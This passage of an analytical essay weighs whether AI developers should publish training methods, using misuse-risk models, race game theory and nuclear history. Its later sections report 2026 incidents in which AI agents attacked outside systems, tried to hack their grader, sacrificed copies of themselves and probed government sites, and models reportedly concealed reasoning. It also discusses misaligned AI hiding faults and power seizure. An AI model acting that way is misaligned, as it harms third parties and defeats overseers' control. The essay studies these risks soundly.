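where q is how useful the model is to that group and e^(−λt) is, as before, the chance that it would still have no substitute.

In Commey's baseline, λ, the rate at which actors obtain a substitute for the model, is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders have a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, adversaries then gain 39% of its full value from release and defenders gain 50%. Opportunists have almost no other way to get such a model, so they gain nearly the full value, about twice as much as defenders.

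Whether release is a good idea then depends on how each group uses its gain. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Defenders gain only 0.11 more than sophisticated adversaries, so release does net good only if a unit in the opportunists' hands does less than about a ninth as much harm as one in an adversary's, even before counting the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Commey calls all his rates illustrative, and nobody has measured them. A modest change in them could put adversaries ahead of defenders.

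His model assumes that the developer's policy on data and training code stays the same, so it does not cover recipes directly. One way to adapt it is to multiply each group's gain by k, the share of the group that could train a model from the recipe within the year:

gain = k × q × e^(−λt)

Opportunists gain the most from weights but almost nothing from a recipe, because their k is practically zero. Most defenders would also gain almost nothing from a recipe. A volunteer who maintains a piece of software can run a downloaded model but can't spend $10 million training one. If half of the sophisticated adversaries and only one in twenty defenders could use the recipe, the gains after a year would be about 0.19 for the adversaries and 0.02 for the defenders. Large technology companies are defenders with enough compute, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that they are also the most likely to discover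 a method themselves.

Published methods do matter little to most malicious users, but the same point removes much of the security argument for publishing. Commey's case for release rests partly on widespread defenders who lack alternatives. A recipe helps those defenders only if someone with chips uses it to train a model and releases the weights, which opportunists can then use too.

### Where a recipe could still help a small group

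**Falling costs.** If the cost of a fixed level of capability falls sixfold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate for methods, a model that costs $100 million to train today will cost about $0.5 million in three years. Someone with the budget of the September 11 attackers could then afford it. *Sovereign by necessity?* implies a slower fall, closer to tenfold over three years, since it says that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 could be replicated for single-digit millions in 2026. The time until a $100 million model comes within an attacker's budget varies accordingly:

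| Attacker's budget | Cost falls sixfold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $69 million (Aum Shinrikyo) | 2.5 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| $900,000 (September 11) | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 6.1 years |
| $50,000 (most European plots) | 4.2 years | 6.9 years | 9.9 years |

These times are too short in one respect, because they assume that the group spends its whole budget on compute and pays its engineers nothing. But they show that a price barrier against small groups is temporary. Secrecy can make it last longer, because much of the fall in the price of training comes from better methods, which outsiders benefit from only if they can learn them.

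This argument for secrecy is also weaker while developers keep releasing open-weight models within a year of the frontier, because small groups can download one instead of waiting three years to train an old model cheaply. Falling training costs would matter most if governments stopped those releases, for example through export rules like the ones China has proposed. Withholding methods would then protect against small groups much more than it does now.

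Falling costs help large developers as well. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets everyone get more for the same money. The largest investors therefore discover dangerous capabilities first and can prepare defences before small groups get them. This head start offers some protection against hacking, because a better model can find and fix flaws first. It offers less against biological weapons if Barnett and Scher are right that these are much easier to make than to defend against.

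A small group could start from an open-weight model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that adapting such a model takes far less compute than training one. For DeepSeek's R1, post-training took only about a fifth of the total compute. Zhang's cost bands suggest that a group could buy enough chips to adapt an open-weight model for $50,000 to $1 million, while a large-scale effort to make a model more dangerous would cost $1 million to $10 million. The lower band is more than most terrorist plots have cost, though the best-funded ones could cover it. The staff would need to know how to alter a model's weights directly, which is the second-highest of Zhang's five levels of technical skill.

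A published post-training method is therefore more likely to help malicious users than a published pretraining method. They would usually still do better to wait, because some laboratory will apply a useful general method to an open model and release the result, as DeepSeek did. The exception is a method for teaching a model a specialised dangerous skill. Responsible developers would not release a model with that skill, so malicious users would have to train one themselves, and a paper explaining how would be hard to replace. This is a good reason to withhold these methods, whatever a developer decides about other post-training methods.

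Models that work with proteins or genetic sequences, such as AlphaFold 2, need much less compute than frontier language models. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, therefore set a lower reporting threshold for them. Developers had to report most models only if they were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23, about 1/200 of GPT-4's estimated compute.

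Specialised data may be the scarce ingredient for such a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's pretraining data can make its capacity for misuse harder to restore than other safeguards do. If so, describing which data gives a model a dangerous ability could be more hazardous than describing its architecture or training settings.

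Few malicious users could make use of published training methods. A model can propose a weapon design, but someone has to build it, and Zhang cites research that identifies hands-on skill as a major constraint on weapons programmes. Zhang's example of a dangerous individual is a radicalised microbiology student with access to a university laboratory, less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. The student might get a lot of help from a finished model but could not train one, whereas a state weapons programme or a wealthy organisation like Aum Shinrikyo could.

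### Misuse and loss of control

Apart from the narrow exceptions above, disclosing a general training method therefore mainly helps well-resourced laboratories and states. This answers only part of the catastrophic-risk case, because disclosure can also help criminals indirectly. If a laboratory gains four months from a threefold better method and then releases its model's weights, everyone who downloads them may get a more dangerous model up to four months sooner, without having read the paper.

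Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for making better use of "adaptation buffers", defined in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so societies should also prepare for AI's effects. On this view, four extra months help only if somebody uses them, for instance to fix software or strengthen checks on the sale of dangerous biological materials. A developer that withholds a method for the sake of the buffer has little reason to keep it secret once that work is done.

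The more serious omission is loss of control. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk to cover only intentional misuse, and they exclude AI takeover scenarios in a footnote. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists dangers that don't require a malicious customer in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. A developer's own staff might misuse a powerful model, or the model might pursue unintended goals while the developer is still training it or using it internally. METR also mentions that people might steal a developer's algorithmic secrets to build their own models, though they would need as much compute as anyone else using the same methods.

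Shevlane and Dafoe's framework extends to accidents. In an appendix they suggest replacing attackers with people who use a technology negligently or put other goals ahead of safety. The organisations in the Goldilocks zone, which can use a method but not discover it, are then the less cautious laboratories that worried Alexander in 2015. Showing that terrorists can't use a method doesn't address the concern about those laboratories. They also note that accidents, unlike attacks, come from a fault in the technology, which favours openness because other researchers might repair the fault if they know about it.

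Secrecy is also less necessary if the danger comes only from well-resourced laboratories. Nobody can negotiate with every potential terrorist, but only a limited number of organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Governments can identify most of them, inspect them and limit their supply of chips. If those measures worked, they would constrain a careless laboratory even if it knew the leading laboratory's methods. If they failed, withholding a method would delay the careless laboratory by the few months it takes to find or copy it.

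## What a careful leader can do with a longer lead

Delaying a careless laboratory by a few months is more useful if a careful one uses the time. Bostrom described in 2017 how it might do so, and at least one leading company has since included a version of his argument in its rules.

### How a lead makes caution affordable

Developers who all have the same algorithms, or even the same source code, differ only in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected openness to leave more developers close to the frontier and shrink the leader's lead. He thought the leader would then lose two options.

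One option is to pause. Part of the work of controlling an AI might depend on the details of the finished system, so nobody could do it in advance. The developer would then have to stop making the system smarter until that work was done. In a close race, a developer that paused could lose the lead to a less careful one, along with any influence over what happened next. If enough competitors were near the frontier, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

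Bostrom gives the example of control work that takes six months after the rest of the AI is fully functional. He didn't specify the length of the lead, but the invented rival from the earlier discussion of delays would have a comparable model after three months if the leader published its method and after about eight if the leader withheld it. With an eight-month lead, the leader can finish the control work about two months before the rival catches up. With a three-month lead, the rival catches up when the work is half done, and if it skips the work itself, it can use its system three months before the leader does.

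The eight-month lead is only an average, because the time a rival takes to learn the method varies. Training always takes the rival three months, so the leader can finish its work in time only if learning the method takes the rival at least another three. At the rate of 2.4 a year used earlier, the chance of that is e^(−2.4 × 0.25), or 55%. A leader that began the work expecting an eight-month lead would therefore have a 45% chance of losing it before finishing. If there were three careless rivals and each learned the method independently, the chance that none of them arrived early would be 17%. Rivals often learn from the same leak or paper, so the real figure would probably lie between 17% and 55%. If the leader published the method, it would have no chance of finishing in time, because rivals would need only the three months for training.

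The other option is a safeguard that makes the AI worse at its job. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The safeguards in use so far add much less overhead. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own models adds an estimated 20% to the computing it covers. If methods improve sixfold a year, a leader could offset a 20% overhead with a lead of about five weeks on methods. Offsetting a hundredfold slowdown would take a lead of more than two and a half years. The comparison is rough, because the sixfold figure is for training and the 20% is for running models. Still, it suggests that a lead of a few months can offset the overhead of monitoring but not a slowdown as large as the one Bostrom imagined.

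He thought the sacrifice might need to be only temporary. The leader could use the time to find a safeguard that requires a smaller sacrifice, or to organise an international agreement that stops anyone from launching the faster, less safe kind of AI.

A leader can spend a lead only once. If it is five months ahead and pauses for five months, it starts the next model level with its rival, unless it has found something new in the meantime. Slowing down instead of stopping doesn't help. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and drops to a fraction s of its former pace while the follower carries on as before. The follower catches up after

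L / (1 − s) months

A leader that slows to half pace uses up a six-month lead in 12 months. It makes six months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains six months for safety work. The time gained equals the lead however much the leader slows, even if it stops completely.

### Who gains power from a lead

A longer lead gives a developer time to be careful, but it also allows that developer to dominate. Bostrom called the question of who controls advanced AI, and for whose benefit, "the political problem", and accepted that openness has an advantage here. If many developers have similar AI, no single one is likely to monopolise the benefits. Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to empower as many people as possible to have it.

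Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, admits the danger too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he ranked the risks of AI falling into the wrong hands. He listed AI companies after authoritarian governments, writing, "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He pointed out that they control large data centres, know best how to use frontier models, and in some cases are in daily contact with hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic is one of these companies, and it generally doesn't publish its capabilities research.

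But sharing methods can also help a small group win. Whether it does depends on what is scarce. If computing power is scarce, sharing the methods favours whoever can buy the most of it, which usually means governments and rich companies. If computing power is plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group might be the one to find it. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Key ideas arrive at a rate r for each researcher-year, and an AI needs k of them. A lone researcher who works for y years has each idea with probability p, and a group of n researchers has each idea with probability q:

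p = 1 − e^(−ry)

q = 1 − e^(−rny)

The group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to have all the ideas. Suppose r is 0.1, the group has ten people and everyone works for one year. The group is about seven times as likely to find any one idea. If the AI needs three ideas and nobody shares, the group is about 290 times as likely to have all three. If two of the ideas are public, the group is only about seven times as likely to have all three.

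This is currently a weak argument against withholding, because a lone researcher who found the missing idea could not afford a frontier training run without a rich backer. It would matter more if a new method made dangerous AI cheap to train, because publishing the earlier ideas would then have brought many more people within one step of building it.

Bostrom also considered the hope that many AIs of similar ability would keep one another in check. He doubted it, because nothing guarantees that the AIs would act in people's interests, and developers who all copied the same published design might also copy the same flaw. Fewer powers might also find it easier to agree on controls over a technology that makes destruction easy and defence hard. However, competitors have less reason to race against a leader that promises to share, and a secretive leader can't easily make that promise believable.

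If the aim is to reduce existential risk, he judged that the effects of a closer race count against openness. He was less sure of this if the aim is to benefit people alive today, because a close race might spread the benefits of AI more widely. In an enormously rich future, getting some share rather than none matters much more to a person than getting a large share rather than a small one.

### When AI speeds up AI research

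In Bostrom's example, the length of the lead is fixed. But if developers use their models to help with their own research, the developer with the best models may improve faster than the others and extend its lead.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI doubles the pace of its research, while the follower's pace stays the same. After t months its lead, measured in months of the follower's progress, is

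lead = 4 + (2 − 1) × t

After a year the lead is 16 months, because the leader began four months ahead and made 24 months of progress while the follower made 12.

This assumes that the follower never gets the same help. But after four months the follower reaches the capability at which the leader's research sped up, and its own research might then speed up too.

| Months since the leader's pace doubled | Lead if the follower never speeds up | Lead if the follower speeds up at the same capability |
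|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months of progress | 4 months of progress |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 |

If the leader and the follower have both doubled their pace, the follower covers eight months of progress in four, so it is still only four calendar months behind. A leader that then paused for six months to do control work would lose its lead. If the follower had never sped up, the leader could do the same work with ten months to spare.

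AI might also speed up the control work. If it halved the time, the six months would become three, and a four-month lead would be enough even in the less favourable case. That speedup seems plausible for writing and running tests, but less so for deciding whether to believe the results, particularly if the AI under suspicion did the work.

If the leader sells its best model, the follower can use it to speed up its own research, even if the recipe stays secret. The 16-month lead therefore requires the leader to keep the model to itself too. Leading companies already do this to some extent. In November 2026, Business Today relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones.

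The doubling is an assumption, and Epoch AI's assessment in April 2026 was more modest. By September Amodei believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He knows what happens inside a leading laboratory, but his company benefits if people believe its models are that good.

A lead that grows like this seems to strengthen the case for secrecy. The leader would gain far more time than the few months one secret method provides, and would lose all the later growth if a method leaked early. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, used to hold a similar view. He thought openness would cause an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power.

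In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically had a new frontier capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and expected them to hide AGI for longer while using it to build still more powerful systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether those systems were trustworthy, and an even smaller group of company leaders and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

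Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned, meaning it lacks the goals its developers intended, while the people in charge believe it has them. Some faults lead an AI to hide them, so even one such fault could be catastrophic if nobody noticed it in time. If the AI did turn out as intended, a handful of people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

He also came to believe that secrecy helps less than he had thought, because rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway and the Chinese government would learn what was happening by spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid its work from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

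*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the danger to democracy. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems that obey only a few leaders could replace those soldiers and officials. The paper lists exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities as one of the main risk factors. A secret and growing lead would create that access.

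These objections are mostly to secrecy about what an AI can do and who controls it. Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists can study them and criticise the developer's safety case, but terrorists can't get the weights. He doesn't ask companies to publish their training recipes, so a developer could accept most of his argument and still withhold its methods.

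Some readers doubted that the two kinds of information would stay separate. In the replies to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that even Kokotajlo's measures would speed up rivals a great deal by showing them which research direction works, helping them raise money and making distillation easier. The reader also thought the comparison with Soviet spying was weak for American companies, which probably don't spy on one another nearly as well, and suggested that a demand for openness might hurt the more careful companies most if those that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety.

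Another reader questioned whether publicity would spread power at all. The reader argued that whoever decides the AI's goals holds the power, and that there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity into that decision. Telling the president would give him the power, while telling the public would probably lead to the government taking control or a flawed vote settling the matter. This is a good reason to doubt that publicity is enough, but it doesn't show that secrecy would be safer, because a small group facing no outside criticism has the same power and is less likely to hear about its mistakes.

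Someone defending Kokotajlo in the replies thought the main question was whether American companies would spend more on safety if their American competitors were further behind. The case for a longer lead depends on the answer, and the record contains a little evidence about it.

### What leading developers have done with their time

Bostrom warned that most groups will probably consider themselves exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented whether or not they are. Their actions when caution requires sacrifices are therefore better evidence of these qualities than their promises.

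Anthropic's decision to hold back its first version of Claude in 2022 is the earliest case. Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so gave up the chance to be first with a product that became very popular. It said it began to release Claude once the gap between its model and the public ones had narrowed. This is evidence that a company will sacrifice commercial advantage. But Anthropic delayed a release, which is easier than stopping development, and the delay ended when other companies had something comparable.

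In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its development of more capable models to safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This company policy is close to Bostrom's argument, and it gives withholding a direct effect on safety. If secrecy keeps Anthropic far enough ahead, its reason for not pausing disappears. This condition can easily fail. Anthropic is months ahead of the Chinese developers, but OpenAI is close to it and sometimes ahead. Anthropic would also have to judge the size of its lead without knowing what its rivals have not released.

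OpenAI did pause while it had a strong competitor, but only after its agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July 2026. According to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), METR investigated and found that the agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

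OpenAI responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and expanded monitoring. It also put its largest planned run on hold and restarted it on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Help Net Security reports that the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's frontier research. Many other workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to safer environments.

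OpenAI paused training a second time in late September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. In another case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

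OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. It set no date, and it seems not to have publicly announced since then that the pause has ended.

So a developer can pause in a close race, which Bostrom feared might be impossible. But the August pause lasted only two weeks, much less than the six months in his example and a small part of the six- or seven-month lead that the top American companies have over Chinese ones. OpenAI also spent the time mostly on containing its agents and watching them more closely, which is useful but doesn't make the next model any more likely to have the goals its developers want. It is hard to tell whether a bigger lead would have led OpenAI to pause for longer, or only to worry less about what it would lose by pausing.

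Anthropic has a better record in one respect, since it told Axios that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. But its agents also attacked outside websites in the summer of 2026. Business Today reports that some employees at the two companies want to stop training new models, and that some fear their executives will put commercial interests first. Researchers at both companies have not found reliable ways to control how the unreleased models behave in internal tests, and some of the models reportedly conceal their reasoning.

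These incidents weaken the idea that a leader's secrecy keeps dangerous AI in safe hands. The agents that broke into outside systems belonged to the companies with the best methods, and keeping those methods secret did not prevent the break-ins. A careless rival with the same models might well have done worse, and might not have told anyone. But the longer a leader stays ahead, the longer its staff are the only people who can study the most dangerous systems at first hand.

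In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. Amodei wrote that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his estimate that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He also warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by building networks of hijacked computers.

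A secret lead is too short for this. A company that slows down alone gains only as much time as its lead, so a leader six or seven months ahead of the Chinese developers cannot gain a year or two. The 16-month lead in the earlier example would be long enough, but to get it the leader would have to let AI accelerate its research for a year, and Amodei wants to slow that acceleration.

He therefore proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with other governments, including China's. Outside evaluators working inside each company would check that it did what it promised. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever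 wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China by restricting chips, preventing the theft of models and blocking unauthorised distillation. If American companies slowed down together, a lead over China would give them time that a lead over one another could not. Withholding methods from Chinese developers would help preserve the lead over China, and this is probably the best use for secrecy in his plan.

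The New Indian Express article criticises this part of the argument, using a game-theoretic model from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the article, Amodei is planning for that outcome. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. Withholding methods would presumably also hold the laggard back without giving it any reason to be careful, and it might make an agreement harder to reach if it convinced China that the slowdown was a trick.

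Kokotajlo agrees that a serious slowdown requires international coordination. His group's scenario *AI 2027* has a happier ending in which the leading developer pauses on its own at the last minute and solves alignment. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called even this a "terrifying path" and said it was not one to aim for.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI as one of the principles. He also complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A legal speed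 limit would apply to a leader however far ahead it was, so the leader's caution would depend less on the size of its lead. Enforcing the limit would be difficult, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside much like one answering customers' questions.

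## Whether uncertainty about rivals slows or speeds a race

A leading developer deciding whether it can pause usually has to guess how far ahead it is. Anthropic's policy on pausing depends on the size of its lead, but OpenAI doesn't tell Anthropic how good its unreleased models are.

A developer can hide its methods, its progress or both. OpenAI, for example, hid GPT-4's training methods but published its exam scores. Publishing a score doesn't make a rival more capable, as publishing a method does, but it changes the rival's idea of who is winning, and that can change how many precautions the rival will skip.

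Uncertainty about rivals could either speed or slow a race. A developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to overtake it may cancel safety tests, and accurate information about the rival's progress would reassure it. But if the rival really is about to overtake it, accurate information might lead it to cancel the tests.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known attempt to model whether uncertainty about rivals slows or speeds a race. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability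 s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − h, where h is the enmity between the teams. At h = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at h = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can catch the strongest by lowering its safety from 1 to 0.5. If μ is 5, cutting corners rarely changes the result.

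Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for its Nash equilibrium, in which each team chooses the safety level that serves it best given what the others are doing. They did this for three conditions, which differ in what the teams know. The solutions for two teams are as follows.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, both teams choose the same s. Suppose one of them lowers it by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning is worth s × h more to it than losing, so it gains d × s × h/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added d to the chance of disaster, which costs it d/2. The gain and the cost balance at

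s = μ/(2h)

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses

s = x/(h + 1)

Weak teams therefore gamble and strong ones are careful.

If everyone knows everything, the stronger team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, the gap between the two capabilities:

s = Δ/h

At that level the weaker team could still win, but only by cutting its own safety so far that it would do just as well to let the stronger team win.

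Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the chance of disaster:

- no information: 1 − μ/(2h), or zero once μ reaches 2h
- private information: 1 − 2μ/(3(h + 1)), or (h + 1)²/(3μ²) once μ reaches h + 1
- public information: 1 − μ/(3h), or h(3μ − h)/(3μ²) once μ reaches h

| Enmity h | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
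|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

These probabilities are far too high to be forecasts, but the comparisons between columns are interesting. Armstrong and colleagues emphasised the surprising result that complete ignorance is always the safest condition, so information makes the race more dangerous. They thought such ignorance was realistic in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.

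The case in which developers don't know their own capability is much less realistic now. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss showed that a frontier developer knows a good deal about its own capability, though it may not know its rivals'. The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and neither is consistently better in the table. Public information is worse when skill matters a lot, and better when enmity and the importance of skill are both fairly low.

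Under private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, which is possible only if both teams are weak. The chance of that falls as 1/μ², where μ is the importance of skill. Under public information, a disaster requires only that the teams are close in skill, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. So as skill becomes more important, public races become safer more slowly than private ones.

More competitors usually increase the risk. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% when no team has any information, and from 67% to 83% in the other two conditions.

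The model can also be applied to publishing methods, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't use it that way. A leader that publishes a method makes the follower more capable and so narrows the gap between them, Δ. Under public information, halving Δ halves the winner's safety, which is Bostrom's later argument against openness. But Armstrong and colleagues also list sharing discoveries among the ways to build trust between teams, and halving the hostility between them, h, would double the winner's safety. The formula supports withholding a method only if publishing it would narrow the gap by more than it would reduce the hostility. It probably would if the rival is a Chinese company. I think this is less obvious for two American companies whose heads already say they want to slow down together.

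### When the best team doesn't always win

In that model the highest score wins for certain. Research isn't like that, since a weaker team sometimes has the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the game, with states in place of teams, but made the winner partly a matter of luck:

chance that A wins = exp(m × k_A) / (exp(m × k_A) + exp(m × k_B))

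Here k is a state's score and m is decisiveness. If A's score is 0.1 higher than B's, A wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 88% when m is 20.

Whether it is safer for rivals to know about each other depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6, and riskier above it. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, so a state gains little by cutting corners even if it knows its rival is close, and a state that knows it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up. When m is high, small differences in score decide the race, so two states that know they are level both have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

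The case for hiding progress is not very strong even in a completely decisive race, at least in that example. As m grows without limit, the game becomes Armstrong's, and his formulas give a risk of about 49% for those values of h and μ, whether information is private or public. The difference in risk between private and public information is larger when skill matters more, as in the second row of the table.

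In the original game, only the winner's precautions matter, because only the winner builds the AI. Real competitors all build and test their systems, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions count. Everyone then takes fewer precautions, because each side bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. If the two sides' precautions count equally and enmity is at its maximum, the safety level in the no-information condition can fall by half. This version seems closer to AI development, where a developer that comes second still has a powerful model on its computers.

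A wide gap can be dangerous too. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe earlier work by Stafford and Trager, among others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A later version, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), found that a laggard which is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that successfully withholds its methods widens the gap, which would probably lower the risk between American companies but might not between the United States and China.

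It is hard to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness, m, is low in early research and high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier models are mostly iterations, and their developers can forecast how well they will predict text, which suggests a high m. But the AI race has no agreed finish line. Followers have stayed within about eight months of the leaders for years without anyone winning, and a company that comes second can still sell its model. Both games also end after one round, whereas real developers respond to each other every few months and could make agreements.

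### The bomb and the missile gap

Nuclear weapons are the usual historical test case. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to hold back results suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. The attempt collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. American physicists organised a more successful system of voluntary censorship in 1940.

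Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether extra effort would be worthwhile. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that it would be. The United States then increased its spending on the bomb to 0.4% of GDP by 1944, and it went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and others had worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown this to be very unlikely, but not everyone was fully reassured.

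This explains the spending reasonably well, but the secrecy less well. Szilard wanted to withhold results when the uncertainty was greatest, because he feared what Germany could do with the method they revealed. The theory doesn't address that motive, because it is about hiding progress.

The censorship also gave rivals information. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American journals had stopped carrying papers on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so it is unclear how much his letter changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two. Still, anyone who knew the field could notice the missing papers. AI companies have less of this problem because almost all of them stopped publishing at about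 the same time, and not publishing is now normal. A company that had published freely and suddenly stopped would attract more attention.

American uncertainty about Germany's progress probably made the race to build an atomic bomb more dangerous. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take up the subject, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". But Daniel Ellsberg has pointed out that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Learning that a rival is far behind doesn't always slow down an organisation that was set up to win a race.

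Niels Bohr distinguished between methods and progress in 1944, when he urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project before using the weapon, but to keep secret how to build one. He hoped this would create enough trust to agree on international control after the war. Churchill was hostile to the idea, and he and Roosevelt decided to keep the project secret. Stalin already knew about it from his spies, so the Western allies failed to hide it from him and got no credit for telling him. Nobody can know whether Bohr's plan would have worked, since Stalin might have wanted his own bomb regardless.

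In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet leadership might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real capabilities.

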